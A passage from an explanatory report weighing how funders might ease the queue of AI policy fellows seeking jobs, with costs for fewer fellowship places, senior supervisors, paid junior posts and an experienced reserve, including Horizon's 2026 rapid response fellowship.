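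Funders could pay for fewer training places. If 300 people rather than 400 looked for work in the hypothetical queue each year, the number competing would eventually fall from 650 to 450, or three per job. Employers would still hire 150, so people would waste less time but no more work would get done. The savings could pay for jobs, though. Stipends for 100 ordinary IAPS fellows cost $1.8 million, enough for about 19 junior posts for a year at Horizon's rates ($78,000 plus a $17,000 benefits payment, if both are annual).

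The argument against cutting fellowship places is that selection is unreliable, so the 100 people who lose a place would include some who would have turned out better than those who kept one. Newcomers without contacts would suffer most, because a fellowship is one of their few ways to get a trusted reference. Many fellows are students or already have jobs, so cutting 100 places would reduce the number of people competing for entry-level roles by far fewer than 100.

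Paying for **more senior staff who can supervise** addresses the limit on supervision employers describe. At Horizon's rates, a supervisor costs at least $207,000 a year and two juniors cost $190,000. If juniors stay for two years, that $397,000 a year funds one junior opening annually, as well as the supervisor's own work. Paying only for the juniors would fund the same opening for less than half the money, but only where somebody has time to manage them.

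A grant for a senior post can also move a supervisor from one think tank to another, leaving a vacancy at the first. It adds supervision only if it brings in someone from outside the field or keeps someone who would have left. Horizon's new senior level and a Talos programme for people with more than ten years' experience both aim to bring in outsiders. Talos puts the cost of a year-long senior placement at €50,000. Talos is still testing whether senior people have more impact than juniors, and hiring managers who distrust career officials could undo much of the benefit.

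**Paid junior posts** help juniors most quickly, and they rely on government staff to supervise them. But the posts are short, so a hundred six-month posts a year provide only 50 full-time jobs on average, and everyone in them needs another job within the year. Some would also replace jobs the host would have funded anyway. That seems more likely at a think tank with its own hiring budget than in a congressional office with no money for a technologist, so Horizon's rule for juniors puts them where this risk is greater.

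The strongest reason to keep training people despite the queue is that demand may rise faster than anyone can train them. Coefficient's Berger makes this argument about regulators. Its weakness is that people leave the queue while they wait. If half of the 250 people in the hypothetical queue gave up each year and nobody replaced them, about 62 would remain after two years and 31 after three.

A recent jump in demand favoured experienced candidates. In July 2026 Horizon opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place people in federal offices as soon as possible, because new models had alarmed policymakers and the government lacked staff who understood AI and cybersecurity. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries from $170,000, a US citizenship requirement and typical experience of at least two to six years. Horizon wanted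 people who could contribute from the first day. Someone who finished a fellowship in spring 2026 and was still looking for a first job would not have been a plausible candidate, unlike someone who finished in 2023 and then worked at the Commerce Department.

That favours keeping a reserve of people in ordinary government, security or technology jobs rather than on short grants and repeat fellowships. Funders could help graduates into such jobs and stay in touch with them afterwards. The average grant in Horizon's Accelerator pilots was little more than a third of an IAPS stipend, and participants can use the money to take a badly paid policy job.
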